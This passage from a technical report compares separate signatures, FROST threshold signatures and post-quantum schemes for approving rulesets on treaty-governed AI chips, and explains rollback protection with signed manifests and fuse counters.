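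Parties can use similar published values to catch a party that sends out false points. Party 3 also publishes 2 raised to its slope, 2^8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Party 2 can then test the 7 it received by checking that 2^7 and 4 × 3^2 leave the same remainder. Both leave 13, so the point passes. A wrong point would fail.

A real protocol needs further protections, for example against a party that waits to see what the others publish and then picks its own line to influence the final key. Generating the key would be the most sensitive step for a treaty, because a mistake there undermines every later signature. The main published specification for joint Schnorr signing, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), leaves this step out and assumes that the parties already have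 securely generated shares. It includes only a version with a trusted dealer, for reference.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Schnorr signatures are well suited to joint signing because they only require adding and multiplying. A single signer with private key x and public key Y = g^x goes through these steps:

1. Pick a random number k, the nonce, and compute R = g^k.
2. Hash R, the public key and the message to get a number c, the challenge.
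3. Compute s = k + c × x. The signature is the pair R and s.

Anyone can check the signature by testing whether g^s equals R × Y^c. The two sides match because g^(k + cx) equals g^k × (g^x)^c. Someone who sees s but doesn't know the nonce k can't solve for the private key x.

Now let parties 1 and 3 sign together with their shares, 10 and 5. Party 1 picks the nonce 4 and announces 2^4 = 16. Party 3 picks 6 and announces 2^6 = 64, which leaves 18. They multiply the two announced values, and 16 × 18 = 288 leaves R = 12. Suppose the hash gives the challenge 5. Each party adds its nonce to the product of the challenge, its weight and its share:

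- Party 1 computes 4 + 5 × 7 × 10 = 354, which leaves 2.
- Party 3 computes 6 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 131, which leaves 10.

The two parts add up to 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so s = 1. A chip that stores the public key 13 checks whether 2^1 equals 12 × 13^5 modulo 23. The left side is 2. On the right, 13^5 is 4 modulo 23, and 12 × 4 = 48, which is 2 modulo 23, so the signature is valid.

A single signer with the private key 7 and the nonce 10 would have produced the same signature, because 10 + 5 × 7 = 45 also leaves a remainder of 1. But neither party revealed its share or learned the private key.

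Each party must keep its nonces secret and never use one twice. If party 1 reused the nonce 4 with the same partner in a session where the challenge was 3, its part would be 5. Anyone who had seen both this part and the earlier one could subtract one from the other to cancel the nonce, then work out that party 1's share is 10.

### What FROST adds

The simple version above has a serious weakness if the parties have many signing sessions open at once. A dishonest party can wait until the others have announced their values in every session before announcing its own. Its choice changes the challenge in each session, and with enough sessions it can search for challenges that add up to the challenge for some other message. The honest parties then send their parts for harmless messages, and those parts add up to a valid signature on a message they have never seen.

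FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg proposed in 2020, prevents this by giving each signer two nonces instead of one. Connolly and colleagues specify it in RFC 9591, part of the series of technical documents on how the internet works. Signing takes two rounds:

1. Each signer picks a hiding nonce d and a binding nonce e, and sends g^d and g^e to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of these values. For each signer, everyone computes a binding factor by hashing the group's public key, the message, the whole list and that signer's number. The signer's actual nonce is d plus e times its binding factor. It then computes its part of the signature as before, and the coordinator adds up the parts.

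In the example, party 1's nonce of 4 could have come from a hiding nonce of 9, a binding nonce of 2 and a binding factor of 3, since 9 + 2 × 3 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11.

The binding factors defeat the attack because they depend on everything in the session. If the dishonest party changes the values it announces, all the binding factors change, and so do the honest parties' nonces. The forged signature would then need a different challenge each time, so the dishonest party can't fix a target and search for challenges that add up to it.

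Two features of FROST suit rival states. First, the coordinator needs no secrets and can't forge a signature, even by conspiring with m − 1 of the signers. Second, the parties can do without a coordinator by sending everything to one another. They need to know who sent each message, but it doesn't matter if outsiders read the messages.

Handling the nonces is harder. An ordinary Ed25519 signer can derive its nonce from its private key and the message, so it doesn't need a source of random numbers. Doing this in FROST could expose a signer's key share, because another party could change its own values and have the same message signed again, producing a second challenge for the same nonce. Each signing device therefore has to generate fresh random nonces, store them between the rounds and then delete them. Restoring a device from a backup made between the rounds could bring back used nonces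 and expose that state's share.

Connolly and colleagues also state plainly that FROST isn't meant to resist quantum computers, and that the RFC is not an internet standard.

### When a signer sabotages the session

Under FROST, everyone who starts a session has to finish it correctly. One wrong part ruins the signature, but the coordinator can find out who sent it, a property cryptographers call identifiable abort. Suppose party 3 in the example had sent 9 instead of 10. The total would be 11, which leaves 0, and the signature would fail. From public values alone, the coordinator can work out that 2 raised to party 1's part should give 4, and 2 raised to party 3's part should give 12. Party 1 sent 2, which gives 4 and passes. Party 3 sent 9, which gives 512 and leaves 6 instead of 12, so party 3 is at fault.

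FROST doesn't identify a party that never answers, and leaves that to its operators. With governments, they may find it hard to tell whether a state that has had a new ruleset for three weeks is stalling or its engineers are still reading the code.

The others also can't just replace a silent signer. They have to start again, because the weights and binding factors depend on exactly who is in the session. Ruffing and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary country, Frostland, where 7 of 13 council members must sign each bill on paper that carries only those seven members' watermarks. If one of them leaves before signing, the paper is useless. Covering every possible group of seven would take 1,716 copies.

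Their solution, ROAST, keeps a queue of members who say they are willing to sign. Whenever the queue reaches seven, the council's secretary removes those members and gives them a copy to sign. Members can rejoin only after correctly signing their current copy, so each can hold up just one copy at a time. If seven members are honest, the other six can block at most six copies, so at least one of the first seven copies will succeed. In a test with 100 signers on different continents and a quorum of 67, the honest signers produced a signature within seconds while the other 33 tried to stop them.

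The conference paper *ROAST* (2022) states that its method also works with other threshold schemes that have one preparatory round and one signing round, can identify signers who send bad parts, and stay secure with several sessions open at once. FROST meets all three conditions.

ROAST needs at most n − m + 1 sessions, which is also the size of the smallest blocking coalition. Under a 4-of-5 rule, that means at most two sessions. Sabotage is therefore manageable for a small group of states, but separate signatures avoid it altogether. Neither method can approve an update that fewer than m parties want.

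### Proving who signed

A FROST signature looks the same whichever parties produced it. If a 4-of-5 treaty used FROST, any of the five states could deny having signed a ruleset that secretly lifted a restriction. With separate signatures, anyone who has the five public keys can see which four keys were used to sign the file. A state could still claim that someone had stolen its key, but it would have to explain the theft, and the other parties would know which key to replace.

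Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* divides threshold schemes into private ones, which reveal nothing about who signed or how many signers were required, and accountable ones, which identify every signer. A company might want privacy for its website's key so that attackers can't tell how many machines they need to break into. A bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer wants to know which three approved a fraudulent one. Boneh and Komlo call a list of separate signatures the trivial accountable scheme and note that it is widely used.

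Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that the parties can't make a private scheme accountable by adding their names to the file before they sign it, because the signers could lie. For example, A, B, C and D could sign a file that names A, B, C and E.

A record of the signing session isn't reliable proof of who signed either. Any m parties who pool their shares can work out everyone else's. In the small example, parties 1 and 3 can draw the line through their points, read off party 2's share and write a record in which party 2 seems to have signed. The parties could prevent this by signing every message in the session with their own keys, but then they would be producing separate signatures anyway.

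Micali, Ohta and Reyzin's *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* describes a more compact accountable scheme, in which any subgroup can sign together efficiently and anyone can verify who signed. For a small treaty, the parties could also create a separate joint key for each possible quorum. A 4-of-5 rule has only five such quorums, so the chip would store five public keys, and the key that matched would identify the four signers. Boneh and colleagues use keys that need all their holders to sign in one of their own schemes, which works well for small groups. But if the chip has to store five public keys anyway, it might as well store one for each state.

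Boneh and Komlo's proposed compromise, TAPS, hides the signers from the public but lets someone with a secret tracing key identify them. Roughly, the signers encrypt an accountable signature and attach a proof that the encrypted contents are valid. For a handful of signers, the result is larger than a list of separate signatures. With five parties, the simpler of the two practical versions uses 24 numbers, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each, while four Ed25519 signatures take 256 bytes.

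Rival states would also have to decide who holds the tracing key. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticises TAPS for assuming that the parties who combine and trace the signature are both honest, and proposes a decentralised version. Boneh and Komlo do allow several parties to share the tracing key, but a state that expected to be exposed could then refuse to help trace the signature.

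The argument from accountability applies mainly when a quorum can outvote an approver. If every approver has to sign, as in Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a valid signature means that all five keys took part, so there is no need to work out who signed.

Proving that a state did not sign something is harder under any method. A state might secretly approve a second, looser ruleset and keep it for later. Petrie and Aarne say that ruling this out would probably require evidence from the hardware of every device that contains the state's private key, but a cheating state could keep an undeclared copy of the key elsewhere.

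### Which method suits a few rival states

| | Separate signatures | Reassembled key | Threshold signature (FROST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the whole private key exists | There is no shared key | On the signing machine | Nowhere, unless m parties pool their shares |
| What the chip stores for five approvers | Five public keys and the quorum rule | One public key | One public key |
| Proof of who signed | Yes | No | Only if everyone must sign |
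| When the parties act | Separately, at any time | Together, at one machine | In two rounds, the second with a fixed group |
| What a saboteur can do | Refuse to sign | Supply a false share, or copy the key | Stall a session, which ROAST can work around |
| Effect of a new member on the chips | They need a new table | None | None |

A careful government would keep its signing key offline in a guarded room. With separate signatures, officials can take the file in, sign it once and bring the signature out, but FROST needs two rounds of communication with the other parties. The signers can complete the first round before there is anything to sign, but each signing device must then store secret nonces until the second.

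The property in the last row of the table is both an advantage and a risk of threshold signatures. The holders of a shared key can pass new shares to a different group without changing the public key, so a state could join the treaty without anyone updating a chip. But the holders can also do this without the chips' owners noticing. Under 4-of-5, any four states together hold enough shares to reconstruct the key. They could issue new shares that exclude the fifth state, or give the complete key to one of the four, and the chips would keep accepting the signatures.

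With separate signatures, those four would have to install a new table of signers on every chip, including the fifth state's own, where that state could see the change. The treaty could also require all five signatures to change the table but only four to approve ordinary updates. A single shared key can't enforce both thresholds, because any four holders can sign anything with it. The parties would need a second key with a higher threshold, and chips that checked each kind of update against the right key.

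Security definitions are also less settled for threshold signatures than for ordinary ones. In *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes*, Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao (2024) found limited agreement on what threshold schemes should guarantee, even after decades of work. Only some models allow for dishonest parties during key generation.

The weakest definition that Cremers and colleagues review protects a message only as long as no honest party has contributed to a signature on it. In a 4-of-5 treaty with one corrupt state, a scheme could satisfy that definition and still let the corrupt state complete a signature after only one honest state had agreed, although the treaty was meant to require three. The next stronger definition rules this out. Cremers and colleagues also showed that an earlier ranking of these definitions was wrong, because a scheme could meet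 the strictest one without meeting the one below it.

Connolly and colleagues cite published security proofs for FROST, so this isn't evidence that FROST is broken. But each government's experts would have to check that the proofs cover the threats they care about and that the signing software matches the proofs. With separate signatures, they would only have to check a standard algorithm and a short counting loop.

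For about five states that don't trust each other, separate signatures therefore look like the better choice. The case is strongest if a quorum can outvote a member. If every party must sign every update, the advantages are mainly convenience and simplicity. Ruffing and colleagues mention that their earlier MuSig schemes let a group use a single public key when all its members must sign.

A state might still prefer a private scheme so that it could refuse a popular update without public criticism. But the other signers would know who had joined the session, so the state could not hide its refusal from the governments most likely to retaliate.

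### Where a threshold signature is worth the trouble

Threshold signatures make much more sense within a single approver. A government might not want any one agency to sign a ruleset alone, so it could split its key among three agencies and require two of them to act. FROST's Ed25519 version produces a signature that verifies as an ordinary Ed25519 signature. The chip stores one public key for that country, and the government can later move a share between agencies without asking its rivals to approve a new table. The agencies all answer to the same government, which can order a saboteur to stop.

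The case for a joint key is stronger still when a bloc of countries acts as one approver, such as a bloc of 20 members, 11 of whom must agree. Each chip could store all 20 public keys and check for 11 signatures, which would take only a few hundred extra bytes. But every new member or change to the bloc's internal voting rule would then require updating every chip in the treaty, with the consent of the other great powers. With a joint key, the bloc could make these changes itself. ROAST would be useful at this size because it needs at most 10 signing sessions, even though there are 167,960 possible groups of 11.

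Aarne and Petrie consider a world of two blocs, each of which trusts its own members but not the other side. They suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. Signing could work the same way, with each bloc holding one joint key and the chip requiring a signature from both. Members of the same bloc are more likely to agree on a trusted office to run the system, so within a bloc they could use TAPS or just keep their own signed records of each vote.

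A threshold signature could also help with chips whose secure boot program can check only one signature. If rival states jointly generated the key pair before production, the manufacturer could build the public key into the chips without otherwise changing their design. This wouldn't work for chips already in use, because the manufacturer has had the complete private key and could have kept a copy.

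It also depends on the algorithm that the chip checks. Many devices use ECDSA, a relative of Schnorr signatures, but FROST doesn't produce ECDSA signatures. Joint signing with ECDSA needs different protocols, and work on standards for them is at an early stage. *Fireblocks-3MI Plan for NIST Threshold ECDSA* (Makriyannis, 2026) was presented in January 2026 at a workshop run by the US standards agency NIST. One team was still planning to submit two such protocols, and Makriyannis argued that the field was mature enough to unite behind a single submission.

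Other approvers cannot see how a state or bloc has divided its key. If the signatures are private, they look the same whether 11 governments took part or one official has the whole key on a laptop. Rivals concerned about theft would want to inspect how the key is held before agreeing to accept its signatures.

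## Signature algorithms that must last as long as the chip

The sizes and signing steps described so far are mostly for Ed25519, a signature algorithm that a large quantum computer could break. In December 2026 the US government also warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, but it did not name the algorithms. An AI chip may have no way to replace its most important signature algorithm, whereas a website can usually change algorithms with a software update.

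### The part of a chip that no update can reach

In secure boot, an unchangeable program checks the first piece of firmware. If that program can check only ECDSA signatures and somebody learns to forge them, a chip's owner could make it run firmware with a forged signature. This would work even if the approvers had sent out firmware that demands a quantum-resistant signature on every later update, because the unchangeable program would still accept a forged replacement without that demand. As Valsorda points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), signature checks protect a system only once it has no vulnerable starting keys left.

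Ordinary computers already have this problem. Many contain a TPM, a small chip that guards secret keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old can sign only with RSA using 2,048-bit keys or ECDSA on the P-256 elliptic curve. Owners who want a newer algorithm have to buy new hardware or keep their keys on disk, where they are easier to steal.

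Forged updates also do more damage than most other cryptographic failures. Someone who can forge a quorum's signatures can write rules for every chip covered by the treaty, whereas an attacker who decrypts one message learns only its contents. The forger could also replace the table of signers, which would lock out the real approvers.

Browser makers treat signing keys differently for a similar reason. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, on 15 March 2027. It will still accept P-256 keys that belong to individual websites. Garrett explains that a forger with an authority's key could impersonate any site.

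Signatures have one advantage over encryption. A spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, but a forged signature works only on a device that still accepts the broken algorithm. The treaty parties would therefore be safe if they retired the algorithm on every chip in use, including those sold years earlier, before anyone could break it.

### How a quantum computer would forge signatures

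Schnorr signatures, Ed25519 and ECDSA all depend on it being hard to work out the private key x from the public key Y = g^x. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that does this efficiently. It uses the values of g^a × Y^b for many a and b. Since Y equals g^x, adding x to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the value unchanged. The values therefore repeat in a pattern that reveals x, and a quantum computer can detect the pattern without trying every possibility.

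In the small example from the previous section, g is 2, Y is 13, the private key is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 23. With exponents a = 1 and b = 1, the value is 26, which leaves a remainder of 3. With a = 8 and b = 0, it is 256, which also leaves 3. Between the two cases, a went up by 7 and b went down by 1.

This attack needs only the public key, so splitting the private key with FROST doesn't help. The attacker recovers the whole joint key without needing any of the shares. If a 4-of-5 treaty uses separate signatures, the attacker has to break four keys, but that is at most four times the work.

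Nobody has shown a quantum computer large enough to do this, but governments and companies are preparing for one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a presidential order requires US federal agencies to finish switching by 2030 instead of 2035, and that Google has set itself a target of 2029.

### The quantum-resistant options and their sizes

NIST has published two main standards for quantum-resistant signatures. ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key is t = A × s1 + s2, where A is a public table of numbers and s1 and s2 are secrets made of small numbers. Without s2, anyone could find s1 with routine algebra. Adding s2 makes this hard, as far as anyone knows, even for a quantum computer.

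SLH-DSA uses only hash functions. The best general quantum method for reversing a 256-bit hash still takes about 2^128 steps, which is far out of reach. NIST also approves LMS and XMSS. These older hash-based schemes have smaller signatures but are dangerously weak if the signer is careless.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | One signature (bytes) | Five keys and four signatures (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
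| Ed25519 (not quantum-resistant) | 32 | 64 | 416 |
| LMS, up to 1,024 signatures | 56 | 1,452 | 6,088 |
| XMSS, up to 1,024 signatures | 68 | 2,500 | 10,340 |
| ML-DSA-44 (lowest security level) | 1,312 | 2,420 | 16,240 |
| ML-DSA-87 (highest security level) | 2,592 | 4,627 | 31,468 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (lowest level, small version) | 32 | 7,856 | 31,584 |
| SLH-DSA-256s (highest level, small version) | 64 | 29,792 | 119,488 |

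The last column gives the combined size of the public keys and signatures for a 4-of-5 treaty that uses separate signatures. At ML-DSA's highest level, five public keys take 5 × 2,592 = 12,960 bytes and four signatures take 4 × 4,627 = 18,508. The total of 31 kilobytes is about 75 times the total for Ed25519, but it is small compared with firmware files, which are often megabytes in size. Permanent memory on a chip is scarcer, but the manufacturer can store a 32-byte hash of each public key there, 160 bytes in all, and let the full keys arrive with the update.

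### The danger of using a one-time key twice

LMS and XMSS are built from one-time signatures. For each one, the signer repeatedly hashes a secret random value and publishes the end of this chain. To sign the digit 3, the signer reveals the value after three hashes. Anyone can keep hashing it to check that it leads to the published end. Anyone can also hash it once more to get a valid signature on 4, though nobody can go backwards to 2. The signer therefore uses an extra chain to sign a checksum, which falls whenever a digit rises.

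Suppose messages have two digits and the checksum is 18 minus both digits. To sign 38, the signer reveals position 3 on the first chain, 8 on the second and 7 on the checksum chain. A forger who raises a digit needs a lower position on the checksum chain and can't compute it. But if the signer also uses these chains to sign 72, revealing positions 7, 2 and 9, the forger can take the lower position on each chain, which gives 3, 2 and 7. That is enough to sign 45, which needs positions 4, 5 and 9. In total, the forger can sign 26 new messages out of 100 possible ones.

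In practice, a signature covers the hash of a file, so a forger would keep making small changes to a malicious ruleset until its hash was one they could forge a signature for.

LMS and XMSS combine many one-time keys under a single public key. With 1,024 one-time keys, a state could sign once a week for almost 20 years, which is long enough for a treaty. But the signing device must record which keys it has used, and restoring it from an old backup could make it reuse one. NIST therefore forbids exporting the private key from the device. A state that wants a spare device must give it its own one-time keys from the start.

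Every signature includes the number of its one-time key, so rivals could watch for reuse, but only among signatures that had been made public. A state might also reuse a key on purpose, so that it could later disown a signature by saying that anyone could have forged it. SLH-DSA avoids these problems, though its signatures are larger. It has so many internal keys that the signer can pick one almost at random each time, and the keys it uses on the message itself stay secure after occasional reuse.

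### What AI models found in late 2026

Two separate sets of findings came out within a week, and news reports sometimes confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattice problems. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with several outside cryptographers, whose views appear in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026). The algorithm exploits the extra structure that makes schemes like ML-DSA efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists three NIST schemes with this structure: the signature schemes ML-DSA and FN-DSA, and the encryption scheme ML-KEM.

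The attack breaks none of the three in practice. Its advantage appears as n, the size of each structured block, becomes very large, but ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and gains security by adding more blocks. CIRG calculated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-DSA-44, many more than the best earlier attacks, which are already infeasible. Its members expect somebody to improve the algorithm soon, and they advise users to choose the highest security level they can. They also mention that an OpenAI result in complexity theory recently led to attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential.

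The other findings are secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them. The companies said that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years early.

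No official source had named an affected algorithm by that date. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of 3 December didn't name one. The most suspected algorithms are those that use elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, including P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519. Valsorda inferred this from an advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting classified systems. The NSA told operators to look for those curves but still allowed RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps.

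Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA. Chrome's decision looks like stronger evidence, but Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google may simply have been following the NSA. Martin also reports that a source told the security writer Bruce Schneier that P-256 was "broken", which cryptographers say of any scheme that turns out weaker than designed.

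It is even less clear whether RSA is affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is safe. Nobody has reported a weakness in LMS or XMSS.

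Anthropic says both companies promptly told the US government. If treaty chips had relied on one of the affected algorithms, one party would have known about the weakness before its rivals and might have been able to forge their signatures. Nothing public shows that anyone can do this in practice. But four of the five sets of algorithms in FROST's published specification use 256-bit curves, so FROST would be a poor choice for a new chip.

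### Why these signatures are hard to split

With Schnorr signatures, the signers' parts add up to a full signature. ML-DSA starts in a similar way. The signer picks a random y, computes A × y, hashes part of the result with the message to get a challenge c, and answers with z = y + c × s1, where s1 is secret. Schnorr reduces the answer modulo a large number, which hides the secret completely, but ML-DSA's numbers have to stay small, so an unusually large answer reveals something about s1.

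Suppose y is a whole number from −10 to 10 and c × s1 is between −2 and 2. An answer of 12 would reveal that c × s1 is exactly 2. The signer therefore discards any answer outside −8 to 8 and starts again. Within that range, every answer is equally likely whatever the secret is. The signer here keeps 17 out of 21 answers, or 81%. Real ML-DSA signers need about four or five attempts on average.

A group can't easily do the same. If four signers each tested their own part, all four would pass only 43% of the time, and less often with each extra signer. If they tested the total instead, they would have to check whether it was too large without anyone seeing it, because the rejected answers are the ones that leak. The weights used to combine Shamir shares are also large, which is awkward when the numbers have to stay small.

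Sedghighadikolaei, Sun and colleagues solve this in *A Full Threshold NIST PQC-Compliant Framework for Distributed Trust* with multi-party computation, a set of techniques for calculating with secret data that no single party can see. Their system, SHIELD, carries out every step of NIST's signing procedure this way, in a fixed number of rounds. Four servers can produce a signature in under half a second even on a slow network. The system stays secure even if all but one of the servers are dishonest.

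SHIELD was designed for US government certificates and would cause problems if rival states used it. Every server has to take part, so SHIELD can't provide a 4-of-5 quorum. It also relies on a trusted authority to create the key, split it and delete the original.

Sedghighadikolaei and colleagues compare it with three earlier schemes. One by Borin and colleagues supports up to six parties, one by Dufka and colleagues supports two, and one by Bienstock and colleagues has no fixed limit. A chip could check signatures from any of the three with ordinary ML-DSA code, but they change how the signers compute the signature, so US federal rules would require experts to validate them again. Borin's scheme looks like the closest fit for five approvers, and its code is public.

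Hash-based signatures are harder still, because the hashes of two shares can't be added to get the hash of the whole secret. Signers would have to compute each hash of secret data jointly, and SLH-DSA-128s uses about two million hashes per signature. Sedghighadikolaei and colleagues describe threshold SLH-DSA as unexplored. With LMS or XMSS, a dealer could split every value on every chain in advance, and the signers would then reveal only the ones they needed, but this again requires a dealer who knows the whole key.

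NIST has called for proposals for threshold schemes, but in January 2026 teams were still presenting their plans. Makriyannis described two ECDSA protocols, one of which works only for two parties. US agencies are supposed to stop using ECDSA by 2030, so they could use a threshold ECDSA standard only briefly, even if NIST decided quickly.

Separate signatures avoid these difficulties, since each approver signs with standard software on its own device. A threshold ML-DSA-87 signature and its public key would take 7,219 bytes, compared with 31,468 for separate signatures and keys, but saving 24 kilobytes hardly justifies the added difficulty. The choice is harder within a large bloc, where a joint key has other advantages but the quantum-resistant replacements for FROST are much less mature than FROST itself.

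### Requiring two algorithms at once

A treaty could guard against an unexpected mathematical break in one signature algorithm by having each approver sign with two unrelated ones. The chip would count an approver only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. CIRG encourages such combinations. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, already has a key type that pairs ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519, according to Valsorda. That pair is a weak choice for a long-lived chip because a quantum computer would break Ed25519, leaving only the lattice-based ML-DSA-44.

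Pairing ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s would be stronger. Five approvers would need about 151 kilobytes, which an AI chip could easily handle. The main drawbacks are that each approver has two keys to protect and that the boot program gets longer. An approver that loses either key cannot sign, and nobody can repair a bug in the boot program because it cannot be changed.

If chips accepted either algorithm's signature during a changeover, a forger would need to break only the weaker algorithm. If both algorithms signed the same SHA-256 hash of the file, as a simple extension of Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode might have them do, anyone who could construct two files with the same hash would defeat both. Each algorithm should therefore process the whole file with a different hash function.

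Adding SLH-DSA to ML-DSA protects against a breakthrough on lattices, which now seems less far-fetched than it did before November. Adding ML-DSA to SLH-DSA helps less, because ML-DSA also needs a secure hash function and so mainly protects against bugs in the SLH-DSA code. If a chip has room for only one permanent signature check, a hash-based one is safer.

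## Stopping chips from running old or conflicting rules

A quorum's signatures show that enough approvers once accepted a file, but not that the file is still the latest. Suppose the treaty parties sign version 7 of the rules in January, which caps a training run at 10^26 operations, and replace it in April with version 8, which lowers the cap to 10^25. The signatures on version 7 are still valid. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode checks only signatures, so a chip that followed it literally would let its owner reinstall version 7 in May. They list protection against this among the features a guarantee processor needs, but leave it out of the pseudocode.

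Three different things can go wrong:

- Rollback. An owner puts an older, looser ruleset back on a chip that already has the newer one.
- Withheld updates. An owner keeps the newer ruleset away from the chip, which carries on with the old one.
- Conflicting rulesets. Approvers sign two different rulesets for the same period, and some chips run one while the rest run the other.

Rollback and withheld updates are old problems in ordinary software. The Update Framework, an open-source design from 2009, defends against both. Uptane, a standard for updating car software, uses many of the same methods. But these designs mainly guard against an attacker who comes between a supplier and a device whose owner wants the update, whereas a treaty chip's owner may be the attacker. Uptane explicitly does not cover attacks in which someone tampers with a component outside the vehicle.

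### What the approvers need to sign

The signed file has to contain more than the rules themselves.

| Item | Example for version 8 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | 8 | Reinstalling version 7 |
| Device class | Second-generation training chips | Loading looser rules written for another kind of chip |
| Start date | 1 April | Some chips switching weeks before others |
| Expiry date | 30 June | Running version 8 for ever |
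| Hash of the previous update | The hash of version 7 | Returning to the official rules after running secret ones |

The signatures have to cover all five items, or an owner could edit the expiry date. Most of the items already appear in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, published by the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The paper lists a sequence number that only increases, an expiry time, device classes and a hash of the software that the update replaces. An earlier IETF draft, *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), suggests using the date and time as the sequence number, which would keep everyone's numbering consistent. That would be awkward on a treaty chip, because the permanent counters described below can only count a few hundred steps.

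Each ruleset contains the hash of the previous update, so a chip can accept it only if that update came immediately before. If some approvers secretly signed a second version 8 with a higher cap, a chip that installed it couldn't later accept the official version 9, which contains the hash of the official version 8. The chip would stop working when the secret rules expired, unless the same approvers kept signing secret successors. However, a chip stored for a year has to process every update it missed. The Update Framework already has devices do this for the file that lists its trusted keys.

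### The acceptance check

When a chip running version 7 receives version 8 on 20 March, it should go through these steps:

1. Count the valid signatures on the whole file, and continue only if they reach the quorum. Until then, none of the dates or numbers in the file are reliable.
2. Compare the device class with the one in the chip's own permanent memory.
3. Check that the version number is exactly one higher than the installed version.
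4. Compute the hash of version 7 and compare it with the hash in the new file.
5. Read the secure clock, and reject the file if its expiry date has passed.
6. Store version 8, but keep running version 7 until 1 April.
7. On 1 April, permanently raise the minimum acceptable version to 8 and start version 8.

If any of the first five steps fails, the chip discards the file and keeps its current rules, so it can still accept a correct file later. The chip must also repeat the signature, version and expiry checks every time it starts, because an owner could swap the stored file while the power is off.

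A treaty chip should raise the minimum firmware version it accepts before it tries to start new firmware. An ordinary device can sensibly wait until the new firmware has started properly, but a treaty chip's owner could exploit that delay by cutting the power during each attempt to start version 8, so that the chip kept going back to version 7. If version 8 fails to start after the minimum has been raised, the chip can enter a mode in which it only accepts updates. A badly faulty version 8 would stop every chip that installed it, so the parties would want to issue it to a small class of test chips first.

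Programmers can also get these checks wrong. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in a version of The Update Framework written in Go that let attackers roll devices back to older software. X41 D-Sec's *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework* (2022) found a high level of security in the Python version. The auditors noted that a readable specification made the code easier to check, which is a good reason for treaty parties to write one too.

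### Counters that can't go back

The minimum version is useful only if the owner can't change it. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses, warns that an attacker could lower a stored version number to bring back old firmware, or raise it to block future updates. It recommends storing the number in fuses and strictly controlling who can write to them.

A fuse on a chip starts as a 0 and permanently becomes a 1 when the chip burns it. A thermometer counter burns one more fuse at each step, so 0001 means 1, 0011 means 2 and 0111 means 3. An ordinary binary counter doesn't work with fuses, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means turning a 1 back into a 0. The chip manufacturer Microchip describes a thermometer counter with 255 fuses that sets the oldest firmware version a device will accept.

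A chip that uses fuses to count versions will eventually run out of them. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes one component of the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer, that has four groups of 32 fuses, enough for 128 version increases. That would last 32 years with a new ruleset every quarter, but only about two and a half years with a new one every week.

A device can save fuses by raising its minimum allowed version less often than its version number. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes this for Caliptra, an open-source security module that Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG might use. A device can run version 10 with a minimum of 7, which allows a return to versions 7, 8 and 9 until whoever deploys the device decides to rule them out. On a treaty chip, that decision would belong to the state that the rules are supposed to restrain. The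 signed update should therefore set the minimum, and raise it whenever an older ruleset is looser than the new one. A treaty chip would also have to leave out the single fuse that turns off Caliptra's version check.

Fuses that record version numbers can also make an attack's damage permanent. In a fast-forward attack, someone with stolen keys signs a file with a very large version number, and devices then reject every genuine update as out of date. The Update Framework recovers from this by having devices delete some of their stored version records after the stolen keys are replaced, but a burned fuse can't be restored. If chips accept only the next number in sequence, an attacker has to forge a long chain of updates to do the same damage.

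Scher and Thiergart call rollback protection critical for rules that change through firmware updates. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears to have this protection, but they think the current version probably isn't secure enough against states. The parties might therefore need new chips.

### Withdrawing a faulty update

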